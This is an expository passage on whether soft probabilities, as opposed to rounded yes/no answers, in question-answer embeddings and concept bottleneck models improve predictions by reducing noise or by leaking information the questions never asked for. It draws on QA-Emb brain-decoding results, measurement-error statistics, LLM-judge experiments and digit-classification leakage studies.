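# Information leakage through soft probabilities in question-answer and concept features

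## How questions become features, and what a soft answer adds

Most machine-learning systems that handle text or images first turn each input into an embedding, a fixed-length vector of numbers, and make their predictions from that. In embeddings learned by neural networks, a single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name, which makes predictions hard to explain. One remedy is to write a list of yes/no questions, ask a model every question about every input, and use its answers as the embedding. Each number is then a question-answer feature, which holds the model's answer to one question, such as whether a sentence mentions a time or whether a bird has black wings.

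The answering model usually assigns a probability to yes, and whoever builds the vector either keeps that number or rounds it to 1 or 0. Keeping it often makes the later prediction more accurate. One explanation is that the probability reduces noise, because it reflects the model's uncertainty and so is a better guide to the correct answer than the rounded value. The other is leakage, meaning that the probability also shifts with things in the input that none of the questions cover, and the predictor exploits those shifts. The difference matters to anyone who reads the vector as a list of answers, because if the gain comes from leakage, a large weight on "mentions a time" may have little to do with time.

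### From a list of questions to a vector

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, built such vectors for text and named the method QA-Emb. They tested it on data from three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The task was to predict the response of each voxel, a small region of the brain, from the words the person was hearing. Each person's scan has about 100,000 voxels.

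GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts, which asked it, among other things, to list semantic properties of narrative sentences and to draw on knowledge from the neuroscience literature. Two smaller language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered every question about the ten words leading up to each point in a story. The researchers coded yes as 1 and no as 0 and averaged the answers over models and prompts. They then trained a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict the brain responses from the answers. The procedure optimises the choice of questions, seeking the set whose answers give the regression the smallest error, and leaves the language models unchanged. Since searching all possible questions is impossible, the researchers had GPT-4 propose candidates and then pruned the pool with an elastic net, a regression that pushes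 the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on two stories not used to fit the regression, averaged over voxels. QA-Emb reached 0.116, a 26% improvement over Eng1000, an older interpretable embedding with 985 word-based features. The language model BERT reached 0.111, and the best embedding from the larger LLaMA models did somewhat better than QA-Emb. In one subject, 29 questions were enough to outperform Eng1000. All these correlations are low, partly because the average includes the many voxels that hardly respond to language. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that uses only 35 questions and still has binary features.

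### Hard answers, probabilities and logits

The model that answers the questions is the answerer. For question *i* and text *x*, it gives a probability of yes, *f*ᵢ(*x*). *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule for turning this probability into a feature, called the hard answer, which is 1 if *f*ᵢ(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The threshold need not be one half; Oda and colleagues got their best results on text similarity, clustering and retrieval with τ near 0.3.

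When the answerer is an open language model, the probability has to be extracted because the model replies in words. *System1-Arena* (2026) ends the prompt with an instruction to reply yes or no, then reads off the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" at the start of its reply. Dividing the probability for "yes" by the sum of the two gives the probability of a yes answer.

This example uses a ten-word snippet from one of the QA-Emb prompts, "he takes too long in there getting the pans from", and three of the 29 questions. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

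| Question | Probability of yes | Logit | Hard answer (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence describe a physical action? | 0.93 | 2.59 | 1 |
| Does the sentence include dialogue? | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Does the sentence mention a specific location or place? | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 |

The logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), expresses the probability *p* on an unbounded scale, and the sigmoid function converts it back to *p*. When the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the logit rises from 4.6 to 6.9, so a linear model that receives logits can react to differences among near-certain answers that are tiny on the probability scale. Both probabilities and logits count as soft answers.

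Three questions allow only eight possible hard vectors, and this snippet gets [1, 0, 1]. A snippet with probabilities of 0.58, 0.46 and 0.97 would get the same vector, even though those probabilities are quite different. The information lost in rounding could be useful in two ways. First, it can show that an answer is doubtful. The true answer to the third question, meaning the one a reliable annotator would give, is arguably no, since "in there" names no place. The hard answer is then wrong, whereas 0.55 at least marks the case as doubtful. Second, the 0.20 for dialogue could carry information about tone, which the question never mentioned. Suppose the answerer gives 0.20 to grumbling, colloquial sentences and 0.02 to descriptions of weather, when neither contains dialogue. A predictor could then use the difference to help tell the two tones apart.

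### The same design for images

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the idea its standard form for images. A concept is a named, human-understandable property that an input has or lacks, so a yes/no question is about one concept. In a concept bottleneck model, the answerer predicts the concepts from the image, and the head then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In QA-Emb, the head is a ridge regression that predicts the brain response instead of a label.

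Koh and colleagues tried the design on two datasets. The first had 11,788 photographs of birds, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour, and the labels were 200 species. The second had 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten graded findings such as bone spurs, and the label was a severity grade. The crowdworkers' notes on the birds were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most notes for that species supported. The "true" answers for birds therefore describe the species more than the individual photograph.

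They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the head learns from the true answers and the answerer learns separately to predict them. The head meets the answerer's output only at test time.
- In sequential training, the answerer learns first. The head then learns from the answerer's outputs, errors and all.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts; as it grows without limit, the model approaches the sequential one.

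For the birds, the sequential and joint heads received logits. Species error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. Training the head on logits instead of true answers therefore did not reduce species error by itself. Joint training, which also uses the label error to adjust the answerer, did reduce it, even with λ at only 0.01. It left the error on the concepts about the same (3.1% against 3.4%). On the x-rays, joint and sequential training tied. In *What’s in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and found no dominant training strategy, but a clear preference for continuous concept values over discrete ones.

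One advantage of the design is that a person can intervene by replacing a predicted answer with the true one and letting the head predict again. Replacing two findings per x-ray cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Logits make interventions awkward because no single logit corresponds to "true". Koh and colleagues used extreme values from the training data, the 5th percentile for no and the 95th for yes. When they fed the joint bird model's head probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder. Logits may also have given the head more usable information.

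Interventions can also make predictions worse. A joint x-ray model with λ set to 0.01 did slightly worse when the researchers supplied the true findings, because its head had learned to rely on concept values that no longer matched the concepts.

### Information that the questions leave out

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits that knowing A gives about B. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one if B is equally likely to be yes or no and A determines which. An answerer that is right 90% of the time on an evenly split question, and errs equally in both directions, provides about 0.53 bits about the true answer. A hard answer can carry at most one bit about anything because it has only two possible values, but a soft answer can carry more.

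The hard answer is computed from the soft answer alone, so rounding can lose information about the label but can't add any. Therefore I(hard answer; label) ≤ I(soft answer; label) for every task and every answerer. A head with limited training data may still fail to use the extra information in the soft answer, or fit noise in it.

Whether the surplus can include anything unasked depends partly on the questions. A question set is incomplete when its true answers omit label-relevant information in the input. Suppose some voxels respond to talk of cooking. None of the three questions in the table asks about cooking, so even a perfect annotator's answers would give the head little information about it. But if the answerer's probability for "mentions a specific location" rises slightly whenever pans or stoves appear, because kitchens are places, the head can use that rise to detect cooking. Knab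 and colleagues write that information an incomplete set fails to cover is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it.

Leakage is information about the label that is in the model's answers but not in the true answers. One published measure of it is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this measure to several kinds of concept bottleneck model. The measure requires the true values to be known.

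### A small gain in QA-Emb

QA-Emb needs a separate language model call for every question about every snippet. To reduce the number of calls, Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to reproduce LLaMA-3 8B's answers on 123,203 snippets. They gave it 674 outputs, one per question, so this distilled model answers all the questions in a single pass. Its answers are probabilities, which can be compared with their rounded versions while keeping the answerer, the questions and the type of regression the same. The figures are mean test correlations.

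| Subject | Original QA-Emb | Distilled, hard answers | Distilled, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTS01 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| UTS02 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| UTS03 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Average | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.113 |

On average (bottom row), probabilities recover most of what distillation lost, but the whole gain comes from one subject. Soft answers hurt slightly in the first subject, made no difference in the second and helped by 0.010 in the third, UTS03. Without UTS03, soft answers would lower the average from about 0.101 to 0.099.

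A difference of 0.002 is also well within the range that other choices in the pipeline produce. The original method scores 0.114 in this comparison and 0.116 in the main results of the same paper. With all 674 questions, using Mistral-7B alone as the answerer instead of LLaMA-3 8B lowers the average from 0.112 to 0.105. The reported standard errors are below 0.001, but they presumably describe the spread across voxels, and a hundred thousand voxels do not compensate for having only three listeners and two test stories. A reviewer of the 35-question follow-up, writing in *Open reviews* (2026), similarly objected that its correlations are low, the absolute differences are small, and an average that does not replicate across subjects should not be the centrepiece.

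If the improvement in UTS03 is real, either noise reduction or leakage would easily explain it. The distilled model's hard answers matched LLaMA-3 8B's 88.5% of the time on the test stories. Many of the mismatches were probably close calls, and soft probabilities would have preserved how close they were. Leakage is possible because all 674 outputs come from one shared internal representation of the snippet. A regression can combine the graded outputs to recover parts of that representation that no single question covers. Those parts would be useful for prediction, since BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, predicts the same brain data about as well as the answers do.

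The probabilities beat the original method in UTS03, 0.142 to 0.136. This could be because they are closer to the truth than LLaMA-3 8B's own answers, or because they carry information besides the answers. The result doesn't show which, and neither does the 88.5% figure, because it measures agreement with another model that also makes mistakes. When Benara and colleagues tested their language models on 54 labelled datasets, accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on whether a text is about mathematics research, because the models said yes to most texts from related quantitative fields. The comparison includes no human answers for the story snippets. If it did, one could fit a regression on those answers and test whether adding the probabilities improves the prediction.

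## The case that soft answers reduce noise

A threshold of one half turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into yes, discarding the difference in confidence. On the noise-reduction view, a soft answer adds back only this confidence. Because the confidence is about the question asked, the feature keeps its meaning and measures the true answer more accurately.

Research on language-model judges, which grade other models' outputs, treats rounding the same way. When a judge is asked whether a solution is correct, it assigns a probability to "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the verdict sampled from that probability as a one-bit degradation of it. One-bit verdicts produce many ties, so they are poor at ranking solutions by how likely they are to be correct.

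### Why hard answers flatten the slope

Statisticians call this problem measurement error. Let T be the true answer to one question (1 for yes, 0 for no), P the answerer's probability of yes, H the hard answer and Y the label. Suppose that Y = a + bT plus unrelated scatter. In QA-Emb, b could be the change in a voxel's response when the text mentions time. The researcher wants to estimate b but has only P or H, not T.

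The argument for P needs two conditions. First, the answerer's errors must be unrelated to the label once the true answer is known. Epidemiologists call such errors nondifferential. For a yes/no exposure such as smoking, *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* defines the term to mean that the measurement misses or falsely reports the exposure equally often whatever the outcome. For soft answers, the condition applies to the whole probability, so among texts with the same true answer, P must give no further information about Y. Second, P must be calibrated. Among all texts that get a probability of 0.9, the true answer must be yes for 90%, and likewise for every other value.

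The first condition implies that, among texts with probability *p*, the average label is *a* plus *b* times the share whose true answer is yes. The second implies that this share is *p*. The average label is therefore *a* + *bp*, a straight line with slope *b*, so a linear regression on the probabilities recovers the true slope.

With hard answers, the slope is the average label among texts marked yes minus the average among texts marked no. This equals b times a multiplier, which is the share of true yeses among texts marked yes minus the share among texts marked no. The multiplier is 1 only if the answerer never errs, and every mistake moves the slope towards zero.

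Epidemiologists also distinguish two kinds of random error, which *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, 2020) reviews. In classical error, measurements scatter around the true value, as the readings of an imprecise instrument do. In Berkson error, the true values scatter around the assigned one. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* gives the example of assigning a group's average exposure to every member. A calibrated probability has Berkson error because texts assigned 0.9 have true answers of 1 or 0 that average 0.9. Berkson error does not bias the slope of a linear regression.

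Regression calibration, a standard correction, uses the same fact. It replaces a noisy measurement with the expected true value given that measurement, which for a yes/no variable is the probability of yes. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* reports that it is the most popular correction in nutritional research, where researchers typically learn the conversion from better measurements of a subsample of participants. The review also warns that the conversion has to include all important covariates. For a list of questions, each probability must therefore be right given the answers to all the others. If a probability of 0.55 for "mentions a specific location" is right on average but too low whenever the text describes a physical setting, the regression will shift some of the weight for location onto the question about settings.

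Machine-made labels raise the same problem, even when they are quite accurate. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) finds that in ordinary regression on yes/no labels from an AI model, the bias remains comparable to the sampling error even if the labels' error rates shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. The QA-Emb training stories have 27,449 time points, which makes 1/√n about 0.6%, while the distilled QA-Emb model disagreed with the model it imitated on 11.5% of answers.

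Differential errors can do much more damage. In a simulation in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), a classifier's mistakes were related to the outcome, and the uncorrected regression gave a slope with the wrong sign. Of the four corrections tested, only the two that used the outcome to model the mistakes were reliable. The argument for soft answers therefore depends mostly on the first condition, which is another way of saying that there is no leakage. The derivation proves that soft answers can help without leakage, but whether a particular answerer meets the condition is an empirical question.

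### A noisy answerer with nothing to leak

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the label simply is the true answer, and the answerer gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 equally often and with perfect calibration. Out of 400 texts:

| Probability of yes | Texts | True answer is yes | Hard answer | Regression on hard answers predicts | Regression on probabilities predicts |
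|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The correct answer is yes for 150 of the 200 texts marked yes and for 50 of the 200 marked no. The regression on hard answers therefore has a slope of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, half the true value, while the regression on probabilities has a slope of 1. The label has a variance of 0.25. The predictions from hard answers have a variance of 0.0625 and so explain 25% of the label's variance, while those from probabilities have a variance of 0.085 and explain 34%.

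None of this gain is leakage, because the true answer completely determines the label. The true answer carries 1 bit of information about the label, the soft answer carries 0.28 bits, and the hard answer carries 0.19 bits. The soft answer recovers some of the information lost to the answerer's mistakes.

If the task were to guess each label as yes or no, both regressions would make the same guesses and be right 75% of the time. Soft answers improve yes/no decisions only when the head has several answers to combine. The 29-question list that Benara and colleagues published for QA-Emb has two near-duplicates, on whether the sentence "mentions" a specific location or place and whether it "references" one. If the answerer gives 0.95 to the first and 0.45 to the second, the hard answers contradict each other, but the probabilities, taken together, still favor yes.

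McCaffrey and Elliott (2008), in *Power of Tests for a Dichotomous Independent Variable Measured with Error*, examined this choice for health surveys in which a yes/no characteristic is not observed but can be predicted. They compared classifying each person as yes or no, using the predicted probability in place of the true value, and fitting a full maximum-likelihood model of the hidden variable. Using the probability was usually more powerful than classifying. For moderate differences between groups, it was typically more than 95% as efficient as the full model. Its efficiency relative to using the true values was roughly the share of the hidden variable's variance that the probabilities explain. That share is 34% in the example above, so detecting a weak effect would take about three times as many texts as it would with true answers.

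Known error rates can also correct the slope without soft probabilities. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) derives a correction that needs only the frequencies of the true categories and the rate of each kind of error. In the example, such a correction would raise the slope from 0.5 to 1, but it could not raise the explained variance above 25%, because the hard answers don't separate the texts at 0.9 from those at 0.6.

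The result also depends on how the probabilities are used. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) considers lending data that do not record race, so analysts have only a probability of each race for each applicant. Its weighted estimator counts each applicant towards each group in proportion to that probability. The estimator is biased only when approval rates differ between races within the same area, and it understated the disparity in the paper's lending data. Weighting the 400 texts this way gives average labels of 0.67 for "yes" texts and 0.33 for "no" texts. The gap of 0.34 is smaller than the 0.5 from hard answers, even though a regression on the same probabilities gives exactly 1.

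### Averaging over the possible true answers

The substitution argument holds for linear heads but can fail when the relationship is curved. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* found this in simulations with error-prone doses. Ordinary regression calibration gave confidence intervals with about the right coverage for the linear effect, but its intervals for the quadratic effect missed the true value too often, especially when Berkson error was large.

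Marginalisation works with any head. The head first learns from true answers which label to predict for each combination of yeses and noes. For a new input, the model computes the head's prediction for every possible combination, weights each prediction by the probability the answerer gives that combination, and adds up the results. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this sum as the expected value of *p*(*y*|*c*) when the concepts *c* follow the answerer's distribution *p*(*c*|*x*), and use it for models whose heads accept only hard answers.

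Suppose a species of bird always has both black wings and a red crown, and no other species has both. A logistic head trained on true answers computes the sigmoid of −15 + 10 × wings + 10 × crown, which is 0.993 if both features are present and at most 0.007 otherwise. For a blurry photograph, the answerer gives each feature a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, both are present with probability 0.36, so marginalising over the answers gives the species a probability of about 0.36. Feeding the two values of 0.6 directly into the head gives the sigmoid of −3, or about 0.05.

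A third option is to fit a new head to the probabilities. With a linear head and a calibrated answerer whose errors are nondifferential, this gives the same predictions as marginalisation. In the noisy-answerer example, a head trained on true answers has a slope of 1, and averaging its predictions gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the same values as the fitted regression.

The two methods differ when the probabilities also contain other information. Under marginalisation, the prediction for a single question always lies on the straight line between the head's prediction for no and its prediction for yes. If the true answer about dialogue is irrelevant to the label, those two predictions are equal, so the result is the same whether the answerer gives 0.02 or 0.20. A head fitted to the probabilities has no such restriction, and would give the dialogue feature a weight if the difference between 0.02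 and 0.20 helped it detect grumbling, as in the earlier example.

Marginalisation also has drawbacks. The number of combinations doubles with each question and exceeds 10²⁰⁰ for the 674 questions of QA-Emb. Havasi and colleagues estimate the average from random samples instead of computing it over every combination. An answerer that treats its questions as independent also assigns some probability to impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. A head fitted to the probabilities can learn that fur and scales exclude each other, which gives it a further advantage unrelated to unasked questions.

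### Questions whose truth has degrees

So far every question has had a definite answer that the answerer might get wrong. "Is this text sad?" is different, because texts can be slightly or overwhelmingly sad. A probability of 0.6 may then mean that the text is somewhat sad, and further checking wouldn't produce a clear yes or no. The degree of sadness is still information about sadness, so it is a second legitimate source of gain.

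Suppose the noisy answerer's numbers, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, are instead the actual degrees of sadness, reported without error, and the label equals the degree. The soft answers then explain all of the variance in the label, while the hard answers explain only 74%, even though each is on the correct side of the threshold. Many of the 29 QA-Emb questions are about matters of degree, such as whether a sentence is grammatically complex or whether it expresses skepticism or disbelief. The question about skepticism or disbelief has the largest average weight.

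Repeated human judgements can show whether probabilities track degrees. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used 3,575 news sentences that five annotators had each classed as factual, mixed or opinion. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each class, then compared only sentences to which a model gave the same hard label. Among sentences labelled factual, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of annotators who also chose factual. The same was true of opinion, for all three models. The mixed class showed no such trend, so a model's confidence in that label did little to predict how people would class a sentence.

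Wang and Li also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each representation and the distribution of human votes, which is zero when the two are identical. On the news sentences, the divergence was between 0.13 and 0.16 for the probabilities and between 0.26 and 0.30 for the hard labels. The probabilities were also closer to the votes on a set of online comments. This comparison favours soft answers almost by construction, since a hard label puts all its weight on one class and can't match a split vote. The pattern within a single hard label is better evidence, though even there a split vote may come from careless or confused annotators as well as from a sentence that lies between classes.

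Probabilities can also match human votes poorly. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested language models on ordinary meaning analysis, in which lawyers ask how ordinary people would understand a term. It compared the models' probabilities for yes and no with the share of people who judged that the term covered a case, and concluded that large-scale pretraining does not prepare models for the task.

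Leakage is also harder to measure when a feature varies by degree. If annotators must record sadness as 1 or 0, their labels omit its degree, and a soft answer that conveys the degree will look like leakage when measured against those labels.

### Averaged answers and judges' scores

If answers are noisy, averaging several attempts at the same question should help. QA-Emb provides a modest test, because its features average the yes/no answers of two language models and two prompts. The average can fall between 0 and 1, so it is a soft answer built from hard ones. With all 674 questions, the averaged features scored 0.116, slightly above LLaMA-3 8B alone (0.112, or 0.114 with worked examples in the prompt) and further above Mistral-7B. Benara and colleagues ran the comparison for three listeners and three lengths of question list, and averaging beat every individual answerer in seven of the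 nine cases. It helped even though it included the weaker model, as one would expect if the models' mistakes partly cancel. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that disagreement between the models also follows the topic of the text.

Averaging several answerers reduces error only up to a limit, because it can't remove the error they all share. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for *m* answerers whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another. Their average has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*). The errors of the six small judges in that study had a mean correlation of 0.78. At that correlation, averaging six judges removes less than 20% of the error variance, and averaging infinitely many would remove 22%. If the QA-Emb models share their mistakes to a similar extent, that would help explain why combining them helped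 so little.

Judges also allow a more direct comparison of soft and hard answers. A judge that scores a text from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score, so one can use either the most likely score (the hard answer) or the mean of the distribution (the soft answer). Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both against human preferences between pairs of responses, using four models and two datasets. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the models scored each response separately and without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

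Most of that improvement comes from ties, where the most likely scores are equal but the mean can still reflect a judge's slight preference. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and a tie counts as half correct. On those pairs, the mean favored the preferred response 72% of the time, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, 35% of the pairs were ties and the mean was right on 69% of them, which accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

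Liu and colleagues also found that soft scores agreed better with human scores than hard ones did, using six small judges on tasks that included summarisation and translation. When they trained models to combine the judges' outputs, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.263 with the most likely scores as inputs, 0.310 with the mean scores and 0.367 with both. They also prove that if a judge's distribution is calibrated, its mean minimises expected squared error, while its most likely score has the best chance of matching the human score exactly. Hard answers are therefore the right choice for some purposes, but the mean suits most regression heads because they minimise squared error.

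These experiments are useful for the dispute because the judge and the human raters answer much the same question. When both rate helpfulness, closer agreement means the judge is answering that question better. The experiments don't perfectly separate noise reduction from leakage, since people may reward length or politeness when they rate helpfulness, and the judge's probabilities could also vary with those.

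Wang and Li come closest to a clean test, although their study uses the model's output in place of a regression's outcome, not one of its inputs. For example, they estimated how much more opinion appears in partisan news outlets than in centrist ones, with human labels for only a small sample of sentences. Their estimator uses the model's output for every text and corrects for the difference between the human labels and the model's output in the sample. One version uses the output directly, while the other first fits a small regression to predict the human label from it. They repeated the analysis with comments that might contain hate speech and with reports of protest events.

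Probabilities beat hard labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset, cutting the error of the estimates by 3.4% to 20.8% in the direct version and by 0.6% to 4.1% in the learned one. The smaller figures are the better guide to question-answer features because a learned regression can rescale hard labels, much as a head does, so the remaining gain comes mainly from information that rounding destroys. In a simulated control, Wang and Li replaced each hard label with a fixed vector of decimals that carried no extra information, and the gain in the learned version disappeared. Decimals therefore help there only if they carry more information about the human answer than the hard label does.

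### When the probabilities are badly calibrated

The argument so far assumes calibrated probabilities, but language models are often poorly calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, and identifies that further training as the root cause. QA-Emb used instruction-tuned models. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that, among eight pairs of base and tuned models, tuning worsened calibration in five and improved it in three, roughly halving the error in two of those three. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.066 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.768 for a much smaller one. This second study estimated confidence approximately from free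 text, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

The question's format also affects the probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) had models choose between the letters A and B, one meaning true and the other false. Swapping the letters changed the probability that models gave the same statement so much that the researchers assigned the letters at random throughout.

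Written reasoning pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o compared two responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its answer distribution was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. The model's answer follows from the one line of argument it has already written, so the soft answer is almost the same as the hard one. Leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 cases where judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean.

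How much harm this does depends on what happens to the order of the probabilities. Suppose the noisy answerer keeps its ranking of the texts but exaggerates its confidence:

| Feature given to the linear regression | Slope | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities: 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.00 | 34% |
| Overconfident: 0.99, 0.8, 0.2, 0.01 | 0.68 | 31% |
| Extreme: 0.999, 0.99, 0.01, 0.001 | 0.51 | 25% |
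| Logits of the extreme probabilities | (different scale) | 30% |
| Hard answers | 0.50 | 25% |

Moderate overconfidence distorts the slope but leaves most of the gain in prediction, while extreme overconfidence removes nearly all of that gain. Logits recover most of the loss because they spread near-certain answers apart, so a head may do better with logits for reasons unrelated to leakage. Wang and Li found something similar with real data. GPT-5.6 Luna gave highly concentrated probabilities for the hate-speech comments, and a log-ratio transformation, which extends the logit to several classes, made them more useful.

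Miscalibration matters most when the probabilities are used uncorrected. Without correction from human labels, Wang and Li's probabilities beat hard labels in only five of the nine comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on the news sentences, the probabilities had an error of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for hard labels. After a correction based on 100 sentences, each with five human judgements, the probabilities had the lower error.

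Researchers who build question-answer features could do the same by collecting human answers to each question for a sample of texts and recalibrating the probabilities against them. This would correct the scale without using the label. Fitting the head directly on the raw probabilities also corrects the scale, and does so without human answers, but it also picks up any other pattern in the probabilities that helps predict the label.

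## The case that soft answers carry unasked information

Noise reduction can make soft answers at most as informative about the label as the true answers, because it requires the answerer's errors to be unrelated to the label once the true answer is known. Soft answers that predict the label better than the true answers must therefore contain information that no question asked for, unless the questions concern things that can be partly true. Experiments since 2021 have found many cases in which soft answers predict the label better, including one in which the true answers were the same for every input.

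### A signal that rounding removes

Suppose the true answer to a question is *c*, which is 1 or 0, and the label *z* is the result of an unrelated fair coin toss. The answerer's probability of yes is *p* = 0.05 + 0.8*c* + 0.1*z*, which gives four cases:

| True answer *c* | Label *z* | Probability *p* | Hard answer *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
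| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

The hard answer is right every time, so there is no noise to reduce. It is also useless for predicting the label, so a head that receives only *h* is right half the time. A head that receives both *h* and *p* can compute 10*p* − 8*h* − 0.5, which equals *z* in all four rows.

A linear head can recover almost nothing about *z* from *p* alone, because *z* accounts for only 1.5% of the variance in *p*. A decision tree could still distinguish the four values of *p*. A linear head could also replace *h* with a second question whose answer depends on *c* but not *z*, since subtracting the right multiple of that answer from *p* leaves *z*. Near-duplicate questions, like the two about locations in the QA-Emb list, could therefore help a head isolate a leaked signal as well as average out noise.

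The answerer in this example is badly calibrated, since the true answer is always yes when it gives 0.85. Replacing each probability with the actual share of yeses would turn 0.85 and 0.95 both into 1 and erase the signal. But calibration does not always prevent leakage. For example, a set of bird photographs might be half from the coast and half from inland, with the feet always hidden. The question is whether the bird has webbed feet, which is true of 80% of the coastal birds and 60% of the inland ones. An answerer that relies on the background gives 0.8 for the coastal birds and 0.6 for the inland ones, and is perfectly calibrated. The hard answer is yes for every photograph. The soft answer reveals with certainty whether the photograph was taken on the coast or inland, while the true answer would give only 0.035 bits about this. Any clue that the answerer uses to estimate an answer can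 reach the head through the soft answer.

### Distance from the boundary

Real answerers can leak information even when no one trains them to. A classifier separates yes inputs from no inputs with a boundary called a decision surface. For a linear classifier, the logit is **w**·**x** + *b*, which is the distance of the input **x** from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector **w**. The hard answer gives only the side **x** is on, while the soft answer also depends on the distance, so it changes with anything that varies in the direction of **w**, including things unrelated to the question.

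In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used this idea to explain a series of small experiments. They showed that leakage also occurs with sequential training, in which the answerer never sees the label. Earlier researchers had blamed it on joint training.

In the best-known experiment, the task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true answers were therefore always no, and a head trained on them could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%. A head trained on the answerer's two probabilities reached 69%. Noise reduction can't account for any of that gain, because a constant answer carries no information about the label, however precisely one measures it.

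The two scores correlated with the images' first principal component, the direction in which the images varied most, at −0.72 and −0.67. That component alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. However, distance from a boundary is a little strained as an explanation here, because the training data contained no 4s or 5s either. The answerer saw only examples of "no" and had no real boundary to learn. Its scores presumably varied because a network's output still depends on the image after training has pushed every output towards zero.

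A second experiment fits the explanation better. The inputs had two features and belonged to one of three mutually exclusive concepts, and the boundary between the two labels cut across the concepts. Test accuracy on the label depended on what the head received:

| Input to the head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True answers | 74.5% |
| Answerer's probabilities (sigmoid outputs) | 89.5% |
| Answerer's unbounded scores | 95.9% |
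| The two original features | 99.3% |

The answerer identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet its outputs predicted the label far better than the true concepts did. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the unbounded scores, the points were arranged much like the original data. The scores were a slightly stretched copy of the input. Applying a sigmoid distorted the arrangement more, which made the label harder to recover. The six-point gap between the two kinds of soft answer came from the choice of whether to apply the sigmoid and had nothing to do with the relevance of the concepts.

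Even meaningless questions can pass on useful information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image lay on. They trained an answerer on these concepts, then used either its hard or its soft values to predict whether the digit was odd or even, averaging the results over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
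|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with hard values | 55.76% | 65.31% | 72.19% | 73.29% | 78.18% | 78.27% |
| Accuracy with soft values | 59.16% | 71.57% | 80.62% | 82.69% | 89.68% | 92.39% |

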